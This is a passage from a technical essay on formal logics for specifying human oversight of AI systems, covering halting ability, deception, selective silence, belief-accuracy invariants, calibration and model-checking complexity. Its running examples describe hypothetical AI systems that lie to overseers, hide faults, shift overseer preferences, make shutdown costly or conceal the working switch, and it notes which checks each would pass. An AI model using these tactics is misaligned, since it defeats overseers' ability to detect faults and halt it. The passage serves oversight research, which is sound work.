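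The earlier conditions are still needed alongside the bound. In the original logic, a rule may mention any proposition in the model, so "if the left switch works, press left; if the right one works, press right; otherwise, do nothing" is a strategy of complexity 3 against the concealing system. An overseer's rules should mention only what she can observe.

Any particular bound is also somewhat arbitrary. Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, ask why a coffee recipe with 10 symbols should be acceptable and one with 11 too complex. They instead look at how the effort grows across a family of models, usually of increasing size, and limit it with a complexity class, such as the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. They say an agent has the ability to achieve a goal if a single program achieves it in every model of the family and computes each move within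 the limits of the class. The program receives a description of the model and the agent's observations so far.

One of their examples is a coffee machine that makes n cups. It counts the requests for sugar, computes the Fibonacci number at that position in the sequence, and distributes sugar according to the number's binary digits. Bob makes the last request, and his cup gets sugar if the number is odd. At least one of any two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers is odd, so he can always get sugar by choosing correctly whether to request it. The most direct way of computing the number takes effort that grows exponentially with n, but the growth is only linear if he stores intermediate results, so he can make the right choice in polynomial time.

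Other goals have no such shortcut. Dima and Jamroga construct a family of games that the player can win only by finding variable values that satisfy a logical formula. A program that tries all the possibilities wins every game in the family, but it takes exponential time, and no polynomial-time program can do the same unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If a shutdown procedure required solving such a puzzle, the overseers could halt the system only in theory.

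A specification also has to require one program for the whole family of puzzles. Each puzzle has a fast program that enters the right answer, so if a different program were allowed for each one, the overseers would count as able to solve them all, even though finding those programs is the hard part. Dima and Jamroga also don't require that the agent can verify that her program works, so the specification has to keep the requirement of de re knowledge alongside the computational bound.

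### Know-how without the wish to use it

The lying, selectively silent, preference-shifting and costly-halt systems each have one switch, and the overseer knows which it is. Pressing it at the next decision is a uniform strategy that halts the system from every state she can't rule out, whether the system is sound or faulty. The strategy has complexity 2 and takes almost no computation. All four systems therefore satisfy every condition in this section, as the honest system does, and only the concealing system fails.

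In these four cases the overseer lets faults through because she sees no sufficient reason to halt. But the truth of Kh halted depends on which situations she can tell apart and what her actions result in. Like the plain control formula, it does not depend on what she wants.

A more demanding requirement could be that the overseer know how to ensure that the system halts if it is faulty and continues if it is sound. She doesn't know how to do this with the lying system, because sound and faulty states look the same to her and a uniform strategy treats them alike. With the honest system, she knows how only if the model rules out false reports, because otherwise the report "sound" leaves both states possible. But a system that reported every fault honestly and had persuaded her not to mind faults would also satisfy this requirement.

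For the costly-halt system, the goal could be that the system is off *and* the services it took over keep running. In the logic of Fervari and colleagues, knowing how to achieve each of two things doesn't imply knowing how to achieve both. The overseer knows how to stop the system and how to keep the services going by leaving it on, but she can't do both, so the system fails the combined requirement. The plain ability formula with this combined goal would be enough to rule out the system, without any mention of knowledge, but its author would have to list in advance every loss that a system might attach to a halt.

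## Modelling lies, deception and selective silence

The overseer of the lying system knows how to halt it but lets faulty rounds go ahead, because she believes its reports. A model that lists the states she considers possible at each moment can record this belief, but not how a report produced it. Dynamic epistemic logic adds this by treating a message as an operation that turns one model of what people consider possible into another.

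### A message as an operation on a model

A single decision about the lying system can be modelled with two states, *sound* and *faulty*. An agent's arrow from state X to state Y means that, in X, the agent considers Y possible. Before the report, the overseer has arrows from each state to both states, so she is unsure which is actual. The system can see its own condition, so its only arrows lead from each state back to that same state. The actual state is *faulty*, but the system reports "sound".

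The best-known version of the logic processes a message by deleting every state where the message is false, so a false message deletes the actual state. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, the logician Hans van Ditmarsch instead builds on an operation that Gerbrandy and Groeneveld published in 1997. This operation keeps all the states and deletes arrows. When one agent speaks to another, the listener loses each arrow to a state in which the speaker does not believe the message, while the speaker keeps all its arrows.

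The overseer therefore loses her arrows to *faulty*, so her only arrow from each state now leads to *sound*. The actual state is still *faulty*, so her belief is false, while the system still believes that it is faulty.

The same deletion applies to every report, honest or not, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes when making it. A speaker who says φ is truthful if it believes φ, lies if it believes ¬φ, and bluffs if it believes neither. The listener can't tell which of these the speaker is doing, and in the basic version of the logic she takes every report to be truthful.

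We write [φ]ψ for "after the message φ, ψ is true". Van Ditmarsch gives rules for working out such statements. For example, after a lie, the overseer believes ψ exactly when she already believed that ψ would be true after an honest message with the same content. Applying the rules repeatedly turns any statement about the effects of a lie into a statement about the situation before it.

We can put this into a concurrent game structure by making the attitude part of each state a belief model of this kind. "Report sound" then becomes one of the system's moves, and it deletes the overseer's arrows to *faulty*. The game structure also adds the explicit agency that dynamic epistemic logic lacks. Van Ditmarsch points out that, without explicit agency, his logic can't distinguish a lie from an event that nobody caused and that two people observed differently. He names ATL among the frameworks that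 do better. The control formula still doesn't account for how the system's reports change the overseer's beliefs, but we can now write a specification that does.

### What the listener does with a report that contradicts her beliefs

Suppose an independent alarm has already convinced the overseer that the system is faulty, so her only arrow leads to *faulty*. The report "sound" now contradicts her belief, and its effect depends on what kind of listener she is.

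A credulous listener accepts everything she is told. If the overseer is credulous, she loses her only arrow and so considers no state possible. She therefore believes every statement, including both "sound" and "faulty". If her plan is to halt when she believes the system faulty and to continue when she believes it sound, the plan now requires her to do both.

A sceptical listener accepts a report only if she thinks it could be true. After the alarm, the overseer still believes that the system is faulty, despite its report to the contrary, and halts it. The report may nevertheless change her opinion of the system. She knows that it can observe its own condition, so she concludes that it lied. If she thought that its fault detector might have failed, she could attribute the report to an honest mistake.

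Modelling a listener who revises her beliefs requires a richer model, in which she ranks the states she considers possible by how plausible they are. She believes what is true in the most plausible states and knows only what is true in all of them. The alarm has made *faulty* more plausible to her than *sound*, without ruling *sound* out. When the speaker then reports "sound", she finds it most plausible that the speaker is honest, less plausible that it is bluffing, and least plausible that it is lying. This ranking takes priority over her old one, which only breaks ties. An honest speaker says "sound" only if the system is sound, so *sound* becomes the most plausible state. She now believes that the system is sound and lets it continue. If she later sees proof of the fault, she rules out *sound* and changes her mind again.

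| Listener | If she was unsure before the report | If she believed "faulty" before the report |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | believes "sound", continues | believes both, so her plan gives no usable answer |
| Sceptical | believes "sound", continues | still believes "faulty", halts |
| Revising | believes "sound", continues | believes "sound", continues |

In the running example the overseer has no alarm and starts out unsure, so the lie works whatever kind of overseer she is. An alarm would protect her only if she were sceptical and it went off before the system reported "sound". If the report came first, she would already believe it and would reject the alarm. A specification that relies on a second source of information therefore has to define how the overseer should weigh it against the system's reports.

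None of these listeners considers how the system decides what to report, so none of them represents the overseer who would ignore the lying system's reports if she knew they were always the same. The listeners also do not learn from experience, which van Ditmarsch leaves to future work. A sceptic who has caught the system in a lie still believes its next report on any matter about which she has no opinion.

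### False reports and lies

In the simplest logic of lying, the speaker is an outside observer who does not appear in the model. Van Ditmarsch compares this speaker to a god if all its messages are true and to a devil if they are all false. Since an outside observer sees the actual state, its lies are its false messages, and it can't bluff. An AI system that appears in the model has its own beliefs, which can be wrong.

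If the system's fault detector misses a fault, the system may believe that it is sound and report this. The report is false, so it counts as a lie by the outside observer's standard, but the system is being truthful. If the detector instead gives a false alarm and the system reports "sound" to stay on, it is lying, even though the report is true. A test for honesty that compares reports with the facts would therefore misjudge both cases.

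If we modelled the system's lie as an outside observer's false announcement that "the system believes it is sound", the system would hear that announcement too. It knows that it is faulty, so it would lose its only arrow and end up believing everything. Van Ditmarsch therefore gives speakers inside the model their own operation.

The five test systems can see their own faults, so for them a false report of "sound" is always a lie. For a real system, whoever writes a specification has to choose whether to check reports against the facts or against the system's beliefs. Checking against the facts requires no access to those beliefs, but it penalises honest errors.

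### Lies that become true

Checking a message against the facts also requires specifying the time at which the facts are assessed. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies false messages that become true because someone announces them. Such a message φ satisfies ¬φ → [φ]φ.

One of their examples is p ∨ □p, where □p means the listener believes p. For the overseer, this could be the report "I am sound, or you believe that I am." If the system is faulty and she is unsure, both halves are false. The report is true only in the state *sound*, so if she accepts it, she keeps only her arrows to that state. She now believes the system is sound, which makes the second half true. An auditor who compared the report with the facts afterwards would find it accurate, even though it gave the overseer a false belief about the fault.

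A true report can also become false when the overseer believes it. "I am faulty and you do not believe it" can be true when the system reports it, but it becomes false as soon as the overseer believes it. A check made afterwards would therefore pass the misleading report and fail this honest one. The specification should compare a report with the situation just before the overseer hears it.

A lie can also become true because people act on it. In a story that Ågotnes and colleagues adapt from a Chinese folktale, Mei wants two friends to come to a party, but each will come only if the other does, and neither plans to. She privately tells each of them that the other is coming, so both come. A system could do the same with two overseers who will each approve its continued operation only if the other approves. If it tells each that the other has approved, and both then approve, the records will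 contain two approvals and two messages that look accurate.

### Deception as an intentionally caused false belief

Van Ditmarsch's logic does not model the speaker's intentions or reasons for lying. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold to be true. It defines belief and intention in terms of behaviour, which avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds.

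The setting is a structural causal game, which consists of a graph showing which variables depend on which and what each agent observes, together with probabilities and payoffs. The definitions depend on how an agent's decision would change if an observation were added to the graph.

- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew that φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known that φ was false.
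- An agent intends to influence something if this influence is the reason for its decision. Had the effect come about anyway, it would have decided otherwise.
- S deceives T about φ if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

Ward and colleagues test the definition on worked examples rather than in experiments. In their war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, then attacks or holds back. The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or spares a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

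In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then meets all the conditions for deception. It gets 2 by defending, but would be attacked and get only 1 if it retreated. A weak signaller would retreat if the target never attacked, so it defends in order to influence the target. The target does not attack, which is also what it would do if it knew the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. It therefore believes "strong", which is false. The signaller does not believe "strong" itself, because it defends whatever its strength, so its behaviour does not respond to "strong".

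Two other examples show what the definition excludes. A submarine that honestly sends the location of a minefield over a noisy channel may mislead the receiver, but it does not intend to. A tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99% accuracy and makes a wrong call intends the player to believe the call, but the umpire believes it too.

The lying system fits the definition much as the weak signaller does. It reports "sound" whatever its condition. The overseer lets it continue in every round, as she would if she knew it was sound, but she would halt it if she knew of a fault. For the system to pass the test for intention, we also have to assume that making false reports puts it at some small disadvantage. The weak signaller has a reason to retreat when there is no threat of attack, but nothing in the running example gives the lying system a reason to be honest when its survival is not at stake.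 Without some disadvantage, it might make false reports even then, and so fail the test.

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test equates belief with what philosophers call acceptance, which means acting as if something were certain. With the overseer's original payoffs, continuing is better than halting only if the probability of a fault is below one in eleven. An overseer with no information puts this probability at one in five, so she halts. The test therefore counts her as believing that the system is faulty, although she thinks it is four times as likely to be sound as faulty.

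The preference-shifting system raises the threshold to one in four, and the costly-halt system raises it to three in eleven. In both cases the overseer's estimate is still one in five, but she now continues, so she counts as believing that the system is sound. She would still halt it if she knew of a fault. Each system acts to make her continue, and acts the same way whether it is sound or faulty. By this definition, both deceive her in every faulty round, although they have told her nothing about faults and her estimate is correct.

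This breadth may suit someone who wants a single condition that catches as many manipulative systems as possible, but it obscures the difference between misinforming the overseer and changing her payoffs, which call for different remedies. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise, and that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

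### From changed beliefs to changed choices

*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) derives choices from beliefs, whereas Ward and colleagues infer beliefs from choices. In its logic, each possible course of events is good, neutral or bad for an agent, who considers it either plausible or not. The agent believes whatever is true in every course of events she considers plausible. An optimistic agent chooses the option with the best plausible outcome, and a pessimistic one chooses the option whose worst plausible outcome is least bad.

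For the overseer, continuing is good if the system is sound and bad if it is faulty, and halting is neutral. When both conditions are plausible, an optimist continues and a pessimist halts. The overseer in the running example halts when she has no information, so she is a pessimist.

The definitions of persuasion and deception are, in slightly simplified notation,

- Persuades(s, h, φ) = K_s [s] X B_h φ
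- Deceives(s, h, φ) = Persuades(s, h, φ) ∧ B_s X ¬φ.

Here [s] means that the system's present choice ensures that the formula after it holds, whatever the others do, and that this was not inevitable. The system persuades the overseer of φ if it knowingly ensures that she will believe φ next. It deceives her if it also believes that φ will be false. If it is instead uncertain about φ, the paper calls this smooth-talking, which corresponds to van Ditmarsch's bluffing. Influence has the same form as persuasion, except that the system ensures a rational choice by the overseer instead of a belief.

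Bonnet and colleagues prove a link between persuasion and influence for optimists. Suppose a persuader makes someone believe that only one option can turn out well. If the persuader also knows that she will be an optimist and free to take that option, then it influences her to take it. They say that similar results hold for pessimists, as in the example of the lying system. Once the overseer believes "sound", the only bad outcome of continuing is no longer plausible. The worst plausible outcome of continuing is then good, while halting is neutral, so even a pessimist continues.

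The paper's example is a bot that sells a painkiller to a man called John. The bot knows that the drug is addictive but assures him that it is not, and he starts taking it. His wife Ann then hides the pills, and he stops. The bot influences John through persuasion, while Ann does so by changing his options, which the paper calls regimentation. The control formula can detect regimentation but not persuasion.

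The paper also classifies deception by the effect the deceiver expects the false belief to have on its victim. Deception is malevolent if the deceiver expects harm, benevolent if it expects a benefit, and reckless if it does not know. In a faulty round, the lying system deceives malevolently if it knows how the fault will harm the overseer. A ban on malevolent deception alone would allow a system to deceive her if it thought continuing was good for her. The logic can't represent the preference-shifting system, because no action in the logic changes how good or bad a course of events is for anyone.

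### Whether selective silence is deception

The selectively silent system hides some of its faults but never says anything false. Modelling it takes three states: *sound*, *reported fault* and *hidden fault*. The overseer knows the system's policy, so when the system stays silent, she loses only her arrows to *reported fault*. In this model she remains unsure whether the system is sound, but she has no false belief.

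Whether the silence is a lie depends on what it means. Van Ditmarsch argues that silence can be a lie, though some philosophers hold that one can lie only by saying something. He cites a logic puzzle in which children who know that they have mud on their faces are supposed to step forward. If everyone knows the rule, a child who knows that she is muddy and stays put has in effect said something false. Similarly, if the rule is "report every fault" and the overseer relies on it, silence means "I am sound", and hiding a fault is a lie. But the overseer in the example knows the system's actual policy. To her, silence means "I am sound, or this is one of the faults I hide", which is true, so on van Ditmarsch's account the system is not lying to her.

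By Ward and colleagues' definition, however, the system deceives her in every round with a hidden fault. She lets it run, as she would if she knew it was sound, but she would halt it if she knew of the fault. The system reports most of its faults, so it does not itself act as though it were always sound. It stays silent about the others to keep running, if we again assume that it would otherwise have some reason to report them.

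The objection is that she isn't mistaken, because her estimate of one in eleven after silence is correct. But the target in the war game can also correctly put the probability of weakness at one in ten after seeing a defence. So in Ward and colleagues' leading example, a well-calibrated estimate already counts as a false belief when the less likely case is the actual one. Anyone who rejects this verdict for the silent system has to reject it for the war game too.

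Bonnet and colleagues treat doing nothing as an action, and they count keeping up a belief that someone already has as persuasion, so silence can persuade. The belief is also not inevitable, since the system could have reported the fault. However, it is unclear whether the overseer believes "sound" after the silence. If she considers a hidden fault plausible, she doesn't believe it, so the system does not deceive her. But as a pessimist she would then halt, whereas in the example she continues. An optimist would continue, but she would also do so with no information at all, which the overseer in the example does not.

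The logic can reproduce both choices if she considers a reported fault plausible but not a hidden one. Before the system reports or stays silent, a fault is plausible, and she would halt. After silence, only *sound* is plausible, so she believes it and continues. In this model, the system deceives her whenever it knowingly hides a fault. This verdict depends on replacing her probability of one in eleven with "not plausible", and Bonnet and colleagues list graded beliefs as an extension they would like to make.

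Bonnet and colleagues do not count the true reports as deception in their logic, although these reports make the silence persuasive. They treat deceiving someone by telling the truth as ordinary persuasion rather than modelling it as a separate category.

A ban on deception could therefore allow or forbid selective silence, depending on which definition of deception it uses. A duty to report every fault the system knows of avoids this dispute. The silent system breaks that duty each time it hides a fault, even if the overseer has learned to expect it and her estimate is correct.

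## Requiring that overseers' beliefs about the system stay accurate

A duty to report every known fault restricts what the system sends, but the overseer can still end up with a false picture if she misreads a report, distrusts it or never sees it. A specification can instead place the requirement on her beliefs. The belief accuracy invariant requires that, at every reachable moment, what the overseer believes about the system on certain listed matters is true. (An invariant is a condition that holds in every state a system can reach.)

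### A pilot's beliefs about an autopilot

An early version comes from aviation, in a case that involved no attempt to deceive. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analysed an incident from a NASA simulator study. A crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain had armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which stops a climb at the selected height. Near that height, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off. Nothing was left to stop the climb, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet only after the captain noticed and intervened.

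Rushby described the autopilot and a pilot's plausible mental model of it as two small state machines. He required that the pilot believe the climb will stop at the selected height if and only if the autopilot is set to stop it there. A program that explores every reachable state found the captain's scenario in a quarter of a second. Each of the first two repairs to the design led to a new mismatch between the machines, and the third repair removed the last mismatch.

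### The two halves of the invariant

"Exactly when" combines two requirements. For an overseer, they are

- no false belief: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(B_h p → p), for every listed proposition p
- no missed fault: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((decision ∧ faulty) → B_h faulty).

The first means that on every run, at every moment, if the overseer believes p, then p is true. The second means that whenever she faces a decision about a faulty system, she believes it is faulty. It applies only at decisions because a fault in the running example arises at the start of a round, before the system can report it.

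Both halves of the invariant cover all runs, which was too strict for the target formula. But the invariant restricts the overseer's beliefs and leaves her choices open, so the honest system satisfies it as long as she reads and believes the reports.

An overseer kept in complete ignorance satisfies the first half. She can't rule out either condition, so she believes neither "sound" nor "faulty" and has no false belief. Ignorance makes her halt in the running example, but it wouldn't if faults were rare enough. If they occurred in only 5% of rounds, continuing without information would be worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, so she would let every fault through while still believing nothing false.

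Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, use the computer security term "opaque" for a system whose observer never knows that a secret event has happened. In the notation used here, this is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬K_h P secret, where P means "now or at some earlier time". Opacity is useful when the secret is someone's access to a confidential file, but it is a failure of oversight when the secret is a fault and the observer is the overseer.

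The second half isn't enough by itself either. An overseer who believes in every round that the system is faulty never misses a fault, and neither does the credulous listener, who believes everything, including contradictions. The first half rules out both because they falsely believe the system is faulty whenever it is sound.

### Which matters belong on the list

An invariant requiring all of an overseer's beliefs to stay accurate would be impossible to satisfy, since even a mistake about the weather would violate it. A workable invariant covers beliefs about whatever would change the overseer's decision.

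The requirement should cover the harm a fault does as well as the system's present condition. Otherwise a system could report every fault but falsely claim that such faults are harmless. The overseer would correctly believe that the system is faulty and still let it continue, because she would expect to gain 10 rather than lose 100.

The list of facts about which overseers' beliefs must stay accurate also includes whether the halt works. If the list includes which switch works, and the specification requires that overseers be neither ignorant nor mistaken about this when they make a decision, then a system that conceals the working switch fails the specification. An overseer who meets this requirement also knows which switch to press, so it covers much of what the know-how condition requires.

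A system's plans are harder to include. A system that is sound today may plan to disable its switch next week. But "it will disable the switch" is neither true nor false at a state of a concurrent game structure, because the system can still make a different move later. The specifier first has to fix the system's strategy, then check whether the switch fails on the runs that strategy allows.

Entries can also be more or less detailed. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) sets out requirements for the alarms on board satellites and similar craft. It distinguishes detecting that something has failed from identifying what failed, and it bases the detail an alarm should give on the available remedy. If the crew would replace a whole block of batteries and sensors, an alarm for the block is enough. An overseer who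 can only halt the system needs to know that there is a fault, but not which one.

### How late the overseer may learn of a fault

Many faults show themselves only after a while. Bollig and colleagues allow for this with a bound D on the number of steps. With belief in place of their knowledge operator, the second half becomes

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(faulty → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F≤D B_h P faulty).

One such requirement is that within D steps of any fault, the overseer believes there has been a fault. If "believes" is replaced with "knows", the requirement has been proved to hold exactly when someone could build an alarm that never sounds unless there has been a fault and is always on from D steps after a fault. The version with knowledge tests whether the observations are sufficient for the right conclusion, and the version with belief tests whether the overseer reaches it.

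Three of their examples show what can go wrong. In the first, the display shows the normal reading before, during and after a fault, so the observer never learns of it. In the second, the display goes blank for one step when the fault occurs. An observer with a memory knows of the fault from then on, but one without a memory loses this knowledge as soon as the normal reading returns. In the third, a warning follows every fault but may take arbitrarily long to appear, so the observer always finds out eventually, but no bound D on the delay holds.

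The bound should be based on how long the overseer has before the damage is done. Bozzano and colleagues base theirs on the capacity of a backup battery, which keeps the equipment running for a while after the power supply fails. In the running example, a fault does its damage in the round it occurs, so reports that arrived one round late would be useless to the overseer.

Rushby relaxed the timing in another way. He modelled a forgetful pilot whose belief about the capture can flip at any moment, but who checks an indicator light before each action. The invariant then fails in many states, so he required the pilot's belief to match the system's state only immediately after the pilot acts, and the design passed. Checking only after actions is risky with a manipulative system, which may succeed by getting the overseer to do nothing. Every opportunity to halt the system should therefore count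 as an action, including those the overseer lets pass.

### Whose beliefs count

If several people oversee the system, a specification could require that at least one of them learn of each fault. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, shows that this doesn't ensure that any one of them can tell when no fault has occurred. A single observer who would learn of any fault within D steps can tell, with a delay. If they have learned of no fault, they can conclude that none had occurred as of D steps ago.

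This does not hold with two observers. In one of Bollig's examples, a signal follows every fault but reaches only one of the two observers, and it could be either, so one of them always learns of the fault. But while no fault has occurred, neither can be sure of that, because the signal may have gone to the other.

If only one of two overseers can press the switch, the signal that there is a fault may reach the one who can't. The specification should then require either that the overseer who can halt the system believe there is a fault, or that the overseers have a reliable way to tell each other. The ban on false beliefs should cover everyone who takes part in the decision.

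### Imperfect detectors and selective silence

Suppose a second honest system has a detector that misses 5% of faults and never gives a false alarm. The system reports everything it detects, and the overseer knows the miss rate. When it reports nothing, the probability of a fault is 0.01/0.81, or one in 81, so she lets the system continue. Its expected value to her is 0.8 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 7, compared with 8 for a perfect detector. But a single possible run with a missed fault violates the strict invariant, so this system fails it, as almost any real system would.

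Engineers have a similar problem with a burnt-out light bulb, because the fault doesn't show until someone tries to turn the bulb on. Bozzano and colleagues therefore let a specification require an alarm only when the observations are enough to establish the fault, a condition they call trace diagnosability. A specification can also require the alarm to be maximal, meaning it comes on as soon as the observations justify it and stays on for as long as they do.

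For an AI system, it matters whose observations these are. If they are the overseer's, a system can excuse itself by withholding the evidence from her. The condition should instead refer to what the system knows:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((decision ∧ K_s faulty) → B_h faulty).

The honest system with the imperfect detector satisfies this requirement, and the selectively silent system violates it. A system could still evade the requirement by switching off its own detector, so the specification must also list the sensors that the system has to keep running.

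Only a condition of this kind can distinguish the selectively silent system from an honest one whose detector misses 40% of faults. In both cases, the probability of a fault after silence is one in eleven, the overseer makes the same choices, and the reports are worth 0 to her. She cannot tell the two systems apart from anything she sees before deciding, and the strict invariant rejects both.

### Calibrated probabilities as a weaker requirement

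A more lenient specification doesn't require the overseer to be certain, only that her probabilities be calibrated. For example, among all the decisions where she thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is faulty, it should be faulty in 20% of them.

The selectively silent system meets this requirement because the overseer's estimate of one in eleven after silence is correct, and so is her certainty after a report. The lying system fails because she puts the probability that a round is faulty at zero when a fifth of the rounds are faulty.

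However, an ignorant overseer can still be perfectly calibrated by saying "one in five" in every round, so the preference-shifting and costly-halt systems, which tell her nothing about faults, pass too. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If faults are common at weekends and rare on weekdays, one in five may be right overall even though it is wrong every day. A stricter version requires her probability at each decision to be the one that follows from everything she has observed.

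The requirement could exclude ignorance by also limiting the overseer's remaining doubt, for instance by requiring her probability of a fault at each decision to be below 2% or above 98%. The system with the 5% detector passes, because it leaves her at one in 81, or about 1.2%. The selectively silent system fails, because it leaves her at about 9%, but so does the honest system with the 40% detector. The limit is therefore reasonable for protecting the overseer from poor information whatever its cause, but not for singling out systems that hide what they know.

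With "faulty" as the only listed matter, the verdicts are as follows.

| System | No false belief | No missed fault | No known fault withheld | Calibrated | Below 2% or above 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, perfect detector | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest, misses 5% | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest, misses 40% | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Concealing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
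| Lying | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Selectively silent | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Preference-shifting | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Costly-halt | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The first column counts the overseer as believing something only if she is certain of it. If being more than 90% confident were enough, she would believe "sound" whenever the selectively silent system said nothing, since the probability is then ten in eleven, or about 91%. She would be wrong in every round with a hidden fault, so the system would fail the first column too.

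### Logics with degrees of uncertainty and belief

*Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* extends ATL with an operator for how uncertain an agent is about a set of statements. The uncertainty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations of truth values that the agent can't rule out, which is known as the Hartley measure. An agent that knows nothing about two unrelated statements can't rule out any of the four combinations, so its uncertainty is 2 bits.

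The paper's example is a coercer who wants to find out how a voter voted on two proposals. In one model, all four combinations remain possible. In another, he has narrowed them to two but still can't tell how she voted on either proposal. A formula requiring that each vote stay secret is true in both models, while the new operator distinguishes the 2 bits of uncertainty in the first from the 1 bit in the second. ATL with ordinary knowledge operators can express the same conditions, but some of the formulas become exponentially longer.

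The voter wants uncertainty to stay above a minimum, whereas an overseer would want it to stay below a maximum. But the measure is too coarse for the running example because it ignores probabilities. It gives the overseer 1 bit of uncertainty about faults both when she has no information and after the selectively silent system says nothing. Shannon entropy, which takes probabilities into account, would fall from about 0.72 bits to 0.44. The paper doesn't use Shannon entropy because its models assign no probabilities to states.

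The logic can also express that the overseer has a strategy for reducing her uncertainty to zero. Requiring only this would repeat the flaw in the control formula, because she would still have that strategy if the system persuaded her not to investigate. An accuracy requirement has to cover what she believes during the system's runs, rather than what she could find out.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, represent belief as a probability. They are concerned about overtrust and cite a fatal crash of a Tesla in autopilot mode. Agents in their games have goals and intentions, and probability distributions model what each agent subjectively knows about the others. They distinguish trust in another agent's competence, which is a belief that it is able to do a task, from trust in its disposition, which is a belief that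 it is willing to. The overseer of the lying system correctly believes that it can detect faults, but wrongly believes that it is willing to report them. A calibration requirement could compare her trust in its disposition with how often the system reports a fault when there is one.

### Objections

In the running example, the modeller labels certain states "faulty", but an AI system that learned its behaviour from data comes with no such labels. Its fault may be a tendency to misbehave in circumstances that have not yet arisen, in which case nobody can say with confidence which states are faulty. What such a system knows or believes is just as unclear. Ward and colleagues define belief in terms of behaviour, which removes the need to look inside the system, but their definition can attribute to an agent a belief that the agent thinks unlikely.

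One reply is to limit the invariant to matters that someone can check without the system's help, such as whether the switch passed today's test or how many copies are running. This answers the objection for the halt and for parts of the system's present condition, but does little to answer it for plans.

The overseer's beliefs are hard to observe too. Rushby acknowledges that an operator's mental model cannot be read directly. He was looking for design flaws, so it was enough to test plausible models, such as those suggested by training materials. But a manipulative system may give its overseers beliefs that no training manual would suggest. It would be safer to have overseers state a probability before each decision, which would also provide the data for checking their calibration.

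Another objection is that a system can keep the overseer's listed beliefs accurate and still mislead her by emphasis. It might report a serious fault in the same tone as fifty trivial ones, so that she knows about the fault but thinks it is trivial. This violates the invariant if the list includes the harm that each fault does. She may also hold all the right beliefs but fail to think of the important one when she decides. Rushby says his method does not cover problems of recall or excessive demands on attention, and the invariant doesn't cover them either.

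Requiring accurate beliefs also doesn't stop a system from changing the overseer's preferences or penalizing her for halting. The preference-shifting and costly-halt systems fail the strict invariant only because they withhold information about faults. If they reported every fault honestly, the overseer in the running example would halt them when they were faulty, because she would value halting at 0 and continuing at −30 with the preference-shifting system, and at −20 and −100 with the costly-halt system. To make her continue despite a known fault, the preference-shifting system would have to raise her valuation of a faulty round from −100 to 0, and the costly-halt system would have to lower her valuation of halting to −100. The requirement therefore forces both systems to make much larger changes, but if they do, she continues while correctly believing that the system is faulty.

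## Which of these conditions a computer can check

The requirements on know-how and belief are useful only if someone can establish that a design meets them. Model checking does this with a program that takes a model and a formula and works out whether the formula is true in the model. How long this takes, and whether any program can do it, depends mainly on what the overseers can see and how much they remember.

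### Perfect information and memoryless strategies

Conditions in plain ATL with perfect information are easy to check. A program can find the states where ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is true by working backwards from the halted states, one step at a time. Each pass adds at least one state or ends the search, so a model with n states needs at most n passes. The time needed to check any ATL formula grows polynomially with the size of the model and the formula. Vester (2013) notes in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* that this holds however much the agents remember.

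However, engineers rarely list states one by one. They describe a system by its variables, and 30 on/off variables give about a billion states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the computational complexity of checking explicit lists of states with that of checking such compact descriptions. In the worst case, checking even plain ATL takes time exponential in the length of the compact description.

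The state-by-state method doesn't work for uniform strategies, because the move chosen in one state fixes the move in every state that looks the same. The program has to consider whole strategies. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the usual method for memoryless strategies, which is to guess a uniform strategy, delete the transitions it never uses, and check that the goal holds on every remaining path. The program handles nested formulas from the inside out.

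A computer can check one strategy quickly, but there may be a great many to check. An overseer with three moves and 20 distinguishable screens has 3²⁰ memoryless strategies, or about 3.5 billion. The problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it had an instant solver for NP problems (those whose proposed solutions are quick to check). Adding knowledge operators leaves it in the same class. The concealing system is an easy instance because the overseer has one screen and three moves at a decision, which gives only three strategies to check, and all of them fail.

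On compact descriptions, the memoryless problem is P^NEXP-complete, so the solver that the computer calls on must handle problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. He and colleagues thereby correct an earlier result that put the problem in a lower class. They also find that requiring de re knowledge can make checking harder. On an explicit list of states, a one-step formula such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X halted takes polynomial time to check if the strategy only has to work from the actual state. If the same strategy must work from every state that some member of A can't rule out, the problem is at least as hard as any in NP. With a lone overseer, checking doesn't become harder in this way, because the program can try each of her moves on all the states that look alike to her.

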